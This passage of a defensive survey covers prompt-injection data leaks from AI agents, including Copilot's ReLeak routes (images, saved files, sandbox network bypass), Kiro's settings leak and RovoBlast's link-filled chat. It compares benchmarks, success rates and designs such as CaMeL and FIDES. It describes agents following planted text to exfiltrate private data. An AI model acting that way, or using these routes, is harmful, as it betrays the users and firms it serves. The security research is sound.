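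The same difficulty arises when people can publish things on the approved service. In May 2025, Invariant Labs described a leak involving the GitHub MCP server, which connects agents to the code-hosting site GitHub. The data left through GitHub itself, which an allow-list for a programming agent would almost certainly have permitted. To stop such a leak, the software has to check which part of GitHub will receive the data and who can read it there.

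### Files, settings and code

Another ReLeak route leaked data after a delay. Copilot can save Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents, and the researchers got it to save one containing a link with confidential data in the address. The data left only later, when Microsoft's background processing opened the file. A check that ran only when Copilot displayed an answer would have had nothing to inspect. Microsoft fixed this flaw on 11 November 2026, four days before the one involving images.

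Amazon's Kiro, a programming environment with a built-in agent, had a similar flaw. According to The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026), a developer had only to open a project containing planted text and send the agent any message to trigger a data leak. The agent read sensitive information on the developer's computer and wrote it into the program's settings, according to ClawBeat's summary of the same title (2026). A feature of the program then started network activity that sent the information out. Mindguard, the security company that found the flaw, tested version 0.7.45 on Windows, and Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.140.

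Saving a document or changing a setting does not itself send data, so a developer listing the agent's outbound routes might omit both. In these two cases, they became outbound routes because other software read the result and acted on it. Output validation therefore has to treat writing a file that another program will open automatically as sending data, and run the check before the write. For settings, the developer could block the agent from changing anything that controls network access, since few requests would need it.

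The remaining ReLeak flaw let researchers send data directly to an outside server from the sandbox where Copilot runs Python programs, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no network connection. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a score of 8.6, and fixed it first, on 17 September. Inspecting the code before running it would be a weak substitute for a working network block, because it is hard to tell everything a program will do by reading it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that the block on outbound traffic was documented. Customers who relied on the documentation had no easy way to discover that the block could be bypassed.

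Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took between four and seven weeks to fix the sandbox flaw and roughly three months to fix the others. A year and a half after EchoLeak, the researchers conclude that "too little progress has been made". Faisal attributes part of the problem to Copilot's new abilities to write files and run code, each of which gave data another way to leave. That explanation fits two of the three routes, but not the third, images, which were already a known problem.

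### Text that arrives as the user's own message

Atlassian's Rovo is an assistant for the company's project-tracking and document products that can connect to outside services such as Slack and Google Workspace. In August 2026 Varonis, a data security company, disclosed a flaw it called RovoBlast. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

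The RovoBlast attack required an employee to click one link. The link opened Rovo in the employee's browser, where the employee was already logged in, and placed the attacker's text in the chat without any warning or confirmation prompt. Rovo could then collect internal material and send it out through its own research agent, which can visit arbitrary websites. Because all of this happened in one run, the record resembled ordinary research.

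The case does not fit neatly into the usual distinction between direct and indirect injection, because an outsider wrote the text but it entered through the user's input box. Provenance-tracking software that labels everything in the user's message as trusted would have mislabeled this text, and the information-flow rule would have allowed the request. The label has to record whether the user wrote the text, so the software must treat anything a link filled in as untrusted until the user has seen it and chosen to send it. Varonis found the same pattern in Microsoft Copilot in January 2026.

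Customers cannot fully remove Rovo from an Atlassian environment, so their main remaining option is to limit what it can read and do. Varonis recommends disconnecting services that Rovo does not need, blocking its access to legal, personnel and finance material, and turning off browsing agents where nobody uses them.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a different Rovo flaw, which PromptArmor reported to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian acknowledged the report and assigned it a case number, but did not answer several follow-ups over more than two months. PromptArmor published while Rovo was still vulnerable. Atlassian has fixed RovoBlast, but that does not show that it has fixed this flaw.

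### The fixed cases compared

| Case | Untrusted source | Data within reach | Outbound route | Check that was missing or failed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Incoming email | Email, files and chats | Image, through an approved Microsoft service | Link removal and image allow-list | May 2025 |
| ForcedLeak | Public web form | Customer records | Image, through an expired domain | Upkeep of the allow-list | 8 September 2025 |
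| SalesBleed | Public web form | Customer records | DNS lookup | Removal of untrusted links | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Incoming email | Email, files and chats | Image, through Bing | Control over where an approved service forwards data | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | Incoming email | Email, files and chats | Link in a saved document | Inspection of links before saving | 11 November 2026 |
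| ReLeak, code | Incoming email | Email, files and chats | Program run by Copilot | Network block on the sandbox | 17 September 2026 |
| Kiro | Project files | Information on the developer's computer | Network activity after a settings change | Control over changes to settings | Version 0.8.140 |
| RovoBlast | Link that filled in the chat | Company documents and connected services | Rovo's web research agent | Confirmation of the message and of the outbound request | By 10 August 2026 |

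The untrusted text comes from sources a business can hardly do without, such as email, sales enquiries and other people's projects that its programmers open. The vendors' fixes, where the accounts describe them, mostly address the route by which data leaves the system, which agrees with Willison's view that this route is usually the easiest part of such an attack to remove. None of the accounts describes a fix that generally stops the model from following planted text.

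### The limits of vulnerability reports

Six of the eight rows concern Microsoft or Salesforce. That reflects where researchers looked and does not show that these companies' agents are worse than their competitors'. A flaw in a product with many business customers attracts more attention than the same flaw in an obscure one. Researchers also have little reason to publish failed attempts, so these reports can't be used to calculate what share of agents would leak. The table is also skewed towards vendors that respond to vulnerability reports, because it includes only fixed flaws.

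The finders all work for companies that sell security products, and their reports sometimes promote those products. Ravia tells readers who ask how to protect themselves that Aim has developed guardrails for the purpose. He later told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak and that such flaws were "endemic" to agents that retrieve documents. The later disclosures lend that prediction some support, but a handful of chosen targets cannot establish how common the flaws are. In the same article, Noma's Sasi Levi says that a low-cost discovery can prevent "millions in potential breach damages", a figure not based on any actual victim or loss.

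Microsoft and Salesforce changed their products in response to the reports, which they would have had little reason to do if the demonstrations had failed. These changes are good evidence that a leak was possible, despite the finders' commercial interest, but weaker evidence for their other claims. Ravia's conclusion, for instance, mentions the "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity, but the attack he describes discloses data without altering it.

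A demonstration also needs to work only once. Ravia reports that his planted email was retrieved when the user asked about various topics but gives no rate, so a reader cannot tell whether an employee would trigger the leak daily or once a year. A severity score of 9.3 reflects how bad the flaw would be if someone used it and how few obstacles the attacker would face, but does not estimate how many people have tried.

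The finders of EchoLeak and ReLeak knew of no real attacks. This is somewhat reassuring, but victims would struggle to notice these leaks. EchoLeak could keep the malicious email out of Copilot's citations, and RovoBlast's traces looked like normal use. A lack of customer complaints is therefore weak evidence that no attacks occurred. Finding no attacks in the vendor's own logs would be much stronger evidence if the vendor explained what it had searched for, but records of real attacks have to come from other sources.

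Secondary accounts can make it unclear whether data actually leaked or only could have. The OECD entry on Capsule Security's findings reports in its title that attacks led to data leaks, but its summary, labelled "AI generated", describes vulnerabilities that researchers discovered. News coverage can also make one account look like several. AIAIAI.FYI says it checked its ReLeak article against one source, a BleepingComputer report. When Faisal wrote, two of the three ReLeak entries in the public vulnerability catalogue were still only reserved numbers, so readers could not yet compare the finder's account with a full official record.

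Vendors do not always accept that a flaw needs fixing. Infosecurity Magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions. Such disputes can depend on whether the company that supplied the parts or the user who connected them is responsible for a dangerous combination.

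## Tests of how often agents follow injected instructions

A vulnerability report shows that someone made a product leak data at least once. To measure how often an agent follows injected instructions, researchers simulate the agent's environment, plant instructions in it repeatedly, and count how many attempts succeed. Published results range from no successful attacks in thousands of attempts to three in four. Models of similar age from the same developer appear near both ends of that range, so much of it comes from differences between the tests.

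### How a test works

A test of the fictional support agent could reuse the question about Larkfield Bakery. The researchers would simulate the sales database and the lookup service, so that no real data could leak, and plant an instruction in the notes field of the bakery's record. The agent's legitimate task would be to say whether the bakery qualifies for the plan. The attacker's goal would be to get the contact's phone number into a call to the lookup service. When the agent stopped, a program would search its tool calls for the number and check whether its answer was correct.

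*AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated testing, describes the usual benchmark test as a user task paired with an injection task, plus a condition that decides whether the attacker succeeded. A program usually checks the condition by reading the tool calls or the state of the simulated environment, though some benchmarks add a language model as a judge. A program can easily detect a phone number in a tool call, but it is much less useful for detecting a subtler leak, such as a hint that a customer pays below the list price.

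The two tasks need separate scores because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero and is useless. Utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes, exposes this. Suppose 100 runs of the support agent came out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Phone number sent | Phone number not sent |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered correctly | 6 | 84 |
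| Question not answered correctly | 2 | 8 |

The attack success rate is 8% and utility under attack is 90%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a human competition that counted an attack only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. Under that rule, the attack success rate here would be 6%. The same paper's automated attacks had to complete only the attacker's task, which would give 8%. The stricter rule makes sense for studying attacks that a user would overlook, but sending someone's phone number to a stranger harms that person about as much whether or not the employee also gets an answer.

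Either figure is conditional on the agent having read planted text. The number of real leaks depends on several other things as well:

```
expected leaks = N × r × p × b
```

Attackers plant N texts, and an agent reads a share r of them while it has private data and an outbound route. The attack success rate is p, and a share b of the resulting outputs gets past any output check. These tests estimate p for the attacks they include. They don't estimate N, and researchers usually set r to 1 by putting the text where the agent is bound to find it. An agent with a p of 5% that nobody attacks will leak less than one with a p of 0.5% that reads thousands of hostile emails.

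### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

The *InjecAgent* benchmark (March 2024) has 1,054 test cases of two types, according to *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024). In the "direct harm" cases, the attacker tries to make the agent use a tool that hurts the user immediately. In the "data stealing" cases, the attacker tries to make the agent obtain private data and then transmit it. An "enhanced" setting adds the same predefined prompt to every attacker goal.

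*AgentDojo*, published in June 2024, has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The agent works in a simulated environment that changes as it acts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) lists AgentDojo's four settings as an office workspace, a bank, a travel-booking system and a Slack team, and counts more than 900 combinations of user and injection tasks. The injected instructions appear inside believable content, such as the body of an email. After the agent finishes, a program inspects the environment to check, for example, whether the agent sent a message or moved money.

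AgentDojo also includes a control in which researchers give the agent each injection task as an ordinary user request, to see whether it can do the task at all. An agent that can't export a calendar for its user will also fail to export it for an attacker, and without the control that failure would look like resistance to injection. This matters when comparing old results with new ones, because a more capable model can complete injected tasks that an older model failed only for lack of ability.

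AgentDojo was difficult for both attackers and defenders in its first experiments, although its creators acknowledged using relatively simple attacks and defences. Developers still use the benchmark, including Meta, which tested its LlamaFirewall guard software on it. VentureBeat reports that attacks in Meta's tests succeeded 17.6% of the time without a defence.

Newer benchmarks use longer and messier tasks. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes WASP, a 2025 benchmark that puts injections into realistic web browsing and distinguishes attacks that make some progress from those that reach their goal. An agent might start the attacker's task but fail to finish it, in which case it has failed to resist the injection but hasn't leaked anything. AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) used, covers shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks, and includes helpful instructions from third parties. If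 every outside instruction in a test is hostile, an agent can get a perfect security score by ignoring them all, but a programmer's agent that ignored a project's installation notes would be of little use.

Attack success rates on these harder tests can be high. ClawSafety, published in April 2026, has 120 scenarios for agents that read email, open files, browse and run code. Across 2,520 trials, attacks succeeded between 40% and 75% of the time on five models, with the highest rate on GPT-5.1, according to Intelligibberish's *Your 'Safe' AI Model Isn't Safe When It Has Agency* (2026).

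PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses more business-oriented tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the older tests can no longer distinguish that model from a perfectly secure one. PromptArmor also advertises the benchmark's high attack success rates, and it bases the attacks on ones its own researchers have found. A high rate is therefore good evidence that a capable attacker could succeed, but poor evidence of how often a typical hostile email would.

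### Attackers who adapt

Attackers who adapt to a defence do much better than fixed test sets suggest. *AutoPI* notes that most published rates still come from fixed sets. A low rate on such a set is best read as the minimum an attacker could achieve. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly concluded from its own early experiments that evaluations need to be adaptive, because testers can find new weaknesses in systems that already resist known attacks.

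Adaptive testing makes models harder to compare, though. If each model faces attacks developed for it, a difference in success rates may come from the models or from the effort and luck that went into each set of attacks. One remedy is to change a single condition at a time. For the support agent, a researcher could keep the model, task and tools the same, and move the planted text from the notes field to the lookup service's reply. Any consistent change in the success rate would then be due to the text's location.

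*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) combines the two approaches in a study of 14 models, using a method that Salbego describes as both adaptive and "isolated-variable". With this design, differences between the models' results are most informative when every model has been attacked with equal effort. Salbego is the founder and chief executive of ClawSecure, which sells security software for agents, and leads its red team, which attacks systems to test them. He therefore has relevant experience and also a commercial interest in how vulnerable agents appear.

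### Why models mistake outside text for instructions

The software that assembles a model's context marks each part with a role, such as system, user or tool. Developers train models to give these roles different authority. A model should use text marked as a tool result only as information and never follow instructions in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models judge a text's role largely by its style rather than by its mark.

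The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity. To train it, they wrapped ordinary passages of web text in each of five role marks, so that only the mark differed between versions of a passage. The probe could therefore learn only how the marks affected the model's internal activity. The researchers then tested it on text that sounded like a user but carried the tool mark. If the marks determined how the model represented the text's role, the probe should have given "user" a probability near zero. In three models, it gave "user" a probability between 79% and 88%.

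This confusion, which the probe measured before the model produced any output, also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In a separate experiment with a different kind of planted text, the researchers rephrased the text to remove its characteristic style but kept its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is stronger evidence of cause than the correlation, because the researchers deliberately changed the style.

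Ye and colleagues add a measurement to David C's argument that a label is only more text to a model. They somewhat overstate their result when they write that the boundary between roles "does not exist" inside the model, since the probes did register the tool mark weakly, at about 9% to 20%. But their account helps explain the gap between fixed and adaptive tests. A model can resist an injection because it identifies the text as coming from a tool, or because it recognises a familiar attack. Both give the same result on a fixed test set, but only the first protects against new attacks.

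The paper's agent experiment fits the second explanation. Ordinary planted commands to send out a private file succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model. An unfamiliar kind of planted text with the same goal succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. A developer who ran only the ordinary test would have concluded that these models were nearly safe.

### Public competitions

Competitions draw on more ingenuity than one research team has. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, runs an online arena where people attack models for prize money. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents there, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*.

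*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition, illustrates the 3.4% figure with a user who talks an assistant into disclosing another patient's medical records. This is direct injection, in which the attacker sees each reply and can adjust the next message. The figure is not a rate for indirect injection, in which an attacker who plants text in a sales record, for example, usually can't see the replies and adjust.

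A later competition, whose results Gray Swan published in March 2026, focused on indirect injection. Its 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts, and no model was immune. Participants had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. This excludes attacks that leak data conspicuously, so the success rates may understate how often data would leak.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers 13 models from nine companies. The test's organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so that nobody could concentrate on a famous model or attack whichever came first. They also turned off extended reasoning where they could, so that models without it would not be at a disadvantage. Three of the 13 kept it on, which makes them harder to compare with the rest. Customers who leave reasoning on for the other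 ten are also using a somewhat different system from the one tested.

Participants could try an attack and read the agent's response before submitting anything for judging, and each such trial counts as an attempt in the paper. Many attempts were therefore probably drafts. The success rate is the number of successes divided by all attempts, including drafts, so a skilled attacker's finished text should succeed more often. The rate is more informative for comparing models than as an absolute number.

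The UK AI Security Institute and the AI companies whose models were tested helped sponsor the competition. NIST says that CAISI also worked on the research paper. Government involvement makes the results somewhat more reassuring, but the companies still had a say in a competition that would score their own models.

Gray Swan has since made the competition a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that companies put around their models. This should bring the tests closer to real products, because the harness is where a developer would put an output check.

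A much less formal test had a very different result. Irarrázaval invited the public to email his personal assistant, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked (Irarrázaval, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*). The agent could reply to email but was instructed not to.

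If the 6,000 attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 0.05% would be unlikely. The evidence is weaker than that, partly because the agent did not reply, so the senders got almost no feedback, whereas Gray Swan's participants could see every response. After about 500 emails, the agent also wrote in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise. Obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat later emails as suspicious, until Irarrázaval changed the setup so that it read each one separately. An ordinary assistant would receive one hostile email among hundreds of harmless ones, with no earlier attacks to alert it.

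Willison (2026) nevertheless found the outcome surprising and consistent with his own experience. He thinks AI companies' efforts to train their models against injection seem to make these attacks much harder.

### Larger models and better training

Irarrázaval suspects that a smaller or less capable model would have done worse. Ye and colleagues' results allow a partial check, because their six models included large and small members of the same families. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models followed ordinary planted commands 26% of the time, while the larger followed them at most 2% of the time. But GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model they tested, also stayed within 2%, about the same as the full GPT-5. Every model failed against the unfamiliar text more than half the time.

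Larger models therefore seem to be more resistant in some families, but training can make up for small size, at least against familiar attacks. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* describes a separate study by Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg, which attributes models' resilience to training and alignment methods. A firm choosing a model for the support agent would learn more from a test of that model in a setting like its own than from the model's parameter count.

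### Developers' own figures

AI companies publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The companies differ a good deal in what they report about prompt injection.

Anthropic has given the most detail, and VentureBeat credits it with publishing attack success rates for four kinds of agent use. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% after 100 attempts, so some test cases must have been far more resistant than others.

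According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones in its tests. The model therefore failed about 287 times in 10,000 on indirect injections and once in 10,000 on direct ones. The security of an agent that reads strangers' text depends mainly on the indirect rate.

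OpenAI's earlier system card for GPT-5.2 included scores on injection benchmarks, but VentureBeat notes that it did not break them down by type of agent or show results over repeated attempts. The original GPT-5 card described more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outsiders, but hours of testing cannot be converted into a success rate.

In its model card, Google called Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet" and claimed increased resistance to prompt injection, but gave no absolute rate. Google's separate safety report on the model included red teaming, but VentureBeat found that it did not cover prompt injection. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025) covers the subject at length, including data-exfiltration scenarios and tests of an undefended model. The paper predates Gemini 3, so its results do not describe that model.

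| Model or product | Published figure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% of attacks succeeded | 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, with the model's safeguards |
| Anthropic's browser agent | 31% hijacked | Before safeguards engaged, as reported by VentureBeat |
| Three recent Claude models | None of 720 attempts succeeded | The Trajectory Labs test of Anthropic's coding agent |
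| GPT-6 Sol | 97.13% of attacks resisted | OpenAI's own test of indirect injection |
| Gemini 3 | No absolute rate | Relative improvement over earlier models |

GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87% (100 minus its score of 97.13) and Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7% come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show which model is safer. Gray Swan chose very strong attacks for its benchmark, and a weaker set would lower any model's rate. The number of attempts matters just as much, since Opus 4.5's rate is 4.7% or 63% depending on how many the attacker gets. A rate measured before safeguards engage describes only the model, so it isn't comparable to one measured with them on, which describes a product that may include filters, approval prompts and output checks.

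Comparisons within one test are more reliable. On the Gray Swan benchmark, The Decoder reports rates of up to 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. A gap that large suggests that Opus 4.5 has a real advantage against those attacks. But even a shared test can favor some models over others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that the automated attacker in one of its evaluations learned its methods against Claude. Attacks developed on one model may work less well on others, so such a test could make Claude look worse than it is relative to other models.

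## Experiments on output checks and restricted designs

The developers' figures often combine a model's own resistance with the effect of the safeguards around it. To measure a safeguard's effect, researchers keep the model and the attacks the same and change only the safeguard. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compared five versions of one small agent in this way. Planted text caused frequent leaks whenever safety depended on how the model reacted to it. The leaks stopped when software limited where data could go or kept the secret from the model that read the planted text.

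### Five versions of one agent

The agent had to summarise a web page. Its context also held a made-up secret, which its instructions allowed it to send to only one trusted address. Text planted in the page was meant to make the agent send the secret elsewhere. The agent's mock tools only recorded what it tried to send, so nothing left the researchers' computer. Each trial consisted of a single decision by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024.

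| Version of the agent | Trials with a leak |
|---|---|
| No defence | 21.2% |
| Web page in a separate input channel | 38.8% |
| Separate channel, with a model fine-tuned to resist injection (SecAlign) | 32.5% |
| Destination allow-list | 0% |
| Planner/reader split | 0% |

The first three figures can't be ranked, so they don't show that a separate channel makes leaks more likely. Rahman and Kim say that results swing by about 13 points between identical runs. That number seems to be a mistake, because the runs they cite had 51 and 64 leaks in 160 trials, a difference of 13 trials but only 8 percentage points. The gap between 21.2% and 38.8% is larger than either number. A better reason for caution is that each version was run only once, with a few fixed planted texts. In a separate test on GPT-4o, rewording a single text moved its success rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, so a different handful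 of texts could easily change the order. The figures do show that none of these three versions came close to stopping the leaks.

The fine-tuned model worked as its developers intended on a familiar kind of injection, ignoring the planted instruction in all 20 trials, while the ordinary model followed it in all 20. The fine-tuned model failed against texts unlike those it had been trained to resist. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a newer version of the method on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded less than 1% of the time, but attackers who could adapt succeeded in 15 of 61 cases.

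Both zero leak counts follow from the designs. The allow-list refused every call to an address other than the trusted one, and the researchers counted a leak only if the secret went to some other address, so no planted text could have produced a leak, whatever the model did. In the planner/reader split, the planted text reaches only the reader, a model that summarises the web page and never has the secret. The planner holds the secret and makes the tool calls but never sees the page. It could still send the secret by mistake, and the paper mentions one such slip in 100 trials without reconciling it with the zeros it reports.

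Such a result shows that the software works as designed. It does not measure how often developers would draw up the list correctly, and Salesforce's list in the ForcedLeak case contained a domain that anyone could buy. Rahman and Kim also tried searching the agent's output for the secret itself, but this was unreliable.

The split kept 90% utility, meaning the summary named the page's main subjects in nine of ten runs. Ten runs are very few, and a summary is an easy case because the planner doesn't need to know what the page contains to choose the next step. Each trial also had only one decision, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would find another route after a refusal or send the secret in pieces.

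### Limits on destinations and tools

An allow-list interferes little with an agent that has few places to send data. The support agent's lookup tool has only one, but a research assistant that follows links from page to page has thousands, most of them unknown in advance, and a sales agent has to email people who have never been customers. A strict list would block much of their work. Rahman and Kim acknowledge this drawback but could not measure it, because their agent never had a good reason to contact a second address. Its task also didn't require sending the secret anywhere. They leave the harder and more realistic case, in which a key must reach one service but no other, to future work.

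Developers can also restrict the tools available to an agent. AgentDojo includes a defence called Tool Filter, in which a model picks the tools a task needs before the agent reads any outside text, and the software removes the rest. Costa and colleagues found that it reduced successful injections against GPT-4o from 152 to 20. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, tested it on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and no attack succeeded. But the agent completed only 6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86% without the filter.

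Restricting an agent's tools fails when the attack needs only tools the task already uses, as He and colleagues point out. An agent that has to summarise a document and publish the summary must have the publishing tool, and planted text can change what it publishes. The researchers call this a data-flow attack, whereas a control-flow attack adds a step the task never needed. In the support agent's case, a phone number in the "company" field is a data-flow attack. Removing the lookup tool would prevent it, but the agent could no longer answer the question, so the software has to check the arguments.

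### A confidentiality instruction

Rahman and Kim also tested whether telling GPT-4o to protect the secret made any difference, running 160 attack trials with the instruction and 160 without it. The secret leaked in 31.9% of trials with the instruction and 38.1% without it. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 25% to 39% and 31% to 46%, overlap, so the instruction may have helped slightly or not at all. This supports OWASP's advice against using the system prompt as a security control.

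A broader instruction that forbade sending the secret in any form did much better, with no leaks in 120 trials. When the researchers removed that general clause and kept a list of specific forbidden behaviours, the secret leaked in 48.8% of 80 trials. Careful wording can evidently help, but a developer would have trouble predicting which version would work.

### CaMeL

CaMeL is a fuller version of the planner/reader split. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced it in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The name stands for "capabilities for machine learning". A capability is a label that records where a value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together.

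A planning model first receives the user's request, which the design treats as trusted, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the question about Larkfield Bakery, the program might look like this:

```
record = read_sales_record("Larkfield Bakery")
reply  = look_up_company(record.company, record.country)
staff  = ask_reader("How many staff?", reply, whole_number)
if staff <= 50:
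    answer("Larkfield qualifies.")
else:
    answer("Larkfield does not qualify.")
```

Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the program and makes the tool calls. The planner does not receive the sales record or the lookup service's reply. In the third line, the interpreter passes the reply to a second model, the reader, which has no tools and returns only a number. Text planted in the bakery's description could make that number wrong, but it could not add a line to the program.

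The interpreter labels each value as it arrives, and a value computed from others inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The policy allows the lookup in the second line because the service is permitted to read the company's name.

The labels add protection that the split alone cannot provide. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that a fixed plan protects which calls run, in what order and under what conditions, but leaves the values open to manipulation. For example, a false staff count could still send the program down the wrong branch. Policies on values also need tools with a clear meaning, such as "send this email". The meaning of "click here" changes with every screen, so it is hard to write a useful rule for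 an agent that operates a computer by clicking.

Some tasks don't suit a fixed plan. If an employee asks an agent to do whatever a customer's email requests, the planner cannot write the steps without reading the email. CaMeL's program can contain branches, but the planner has to write them in advance.

He and colleagues tested CaMeL on 882 AgentDojo cases with four kinds of fixed attack, and none succeeded on either of two models. However, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.6% to 38.0% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 59.8% to 37.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. A task on Gemini took an average of 165 seconds with CaMeL, compared with 11 seconds for the undefended agent. He and colleagues were presenting a competing defence, so they had some interest in showing CaMeL's drawbacks, but Kolluri and colleagues also report that designs of this kind can lower task completion by up to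 30%.

When attacks were present, however, the two agents on Gemini completed nearly the same share of tasks, 42.5% with CaMeL and 42.7% without it, because the attacks disrupted so much of the undefended agent's work. CaMeL therefore reduces task completion mainly for users who are not under attack, and on an ordinary day that includes nearly all users.

### Later work on fixed plans

CaMeL checks a call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may do a lot of work before CaMeL blocks the last step. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into states and transitions, then use a model checker, which examines every possible path, to look for rule violations.

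In one sample plan, the agent reads a chat channel, asks the reader to find Bob's email address in the messages, and sends Bob a note. A sample rule says that an untrusted source must never supply the recipient of a direct message, so the plan fails before the agent has read anything. The planning model then receives a description of the failure so that it can try again. The rule would stop an attacker who had posted a false address in the channel, but it would also stop a user who wanted the agent to find Bob's address there. The method also treats loops approximately, so it may reject some safe plans.

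*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an agent built in a small programming language with a formally verified interpreter, tests it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and compares its protections with CaMeL's. The paper reports holes in CaMeL's defences, so CaMeL's perfect score on fixed attacks does not show that its rules cover every flow of data. The paper's own agent needed softer defences for some kinds of task, although the language required the programmer to state each exception explicitly.

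An attacker can also influence a plan through tool descriptions, because a planner usually reads them before it starts. *SPA* describes a system called ACE, whose planner receives only the user's request and generates "abstract tools" that would meet it. ACE then looks for installed tools that match. A malicious description cannot influence the plan directly, but the task fails if no installed tool matches or the request is too vague to define an abstract tool.

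### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues published in May 2025, hides restricted data from the planning model behind placeholders called variables. It lets the agent plan one step at a time. FIDES hides a field only if the field's label is more restrictive than the context's label, so the model has more information about its task than a planner that receives no results.

When the model uses a variable in a call, the software labels the hidden value separately from the decision to make the call. A policy can then require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source while allowing the body to come from the web.

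If the model needs information from a variable, it can query a reader model without tools, whose answer goes into another variable with the same restrictions. It can also open the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label, which limits every later call. Before each call, the software checks the information-flow rule. If the call breaks the rule, the software refuses it and reports the refusal to the model, which can try something else.

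Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using the attack that the benchmark's leaderboard listed as most effective against that model. An ordinary agent without checks allowed 152 successful injections. FIDES with its policy checks turned off allowed 21, because the model could still open variables and act on their contents. With the checks on, no injection succeeded.

FIDES's result of zero successful attacks depends on nearly ideal labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the software knew in advance where every attack would appear. A firm labelling its own data would have to predict where attacks would appear. AgentDojo's automatic scoring also recorded three successes against FIDES, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them. Across the various agents, the cases they discounted included calls that the software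 had blocked, actions that the policy permitted, and changes to text that leaked nothing.

An ordinary agent with the same checks also allowed no injections, so the advantage of FIDES is that it completes more work. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
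| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged across the four settings, the unchecked agent completed about 84% of tasks, the basic planner with checks 42%, and FIDES 50%. The paper emphasises that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the basic planner, but FIDES completed about 34 percentage points fewer than the unchecked agent. A better model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, reduced this loss. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the basic planner grew to 16 points.

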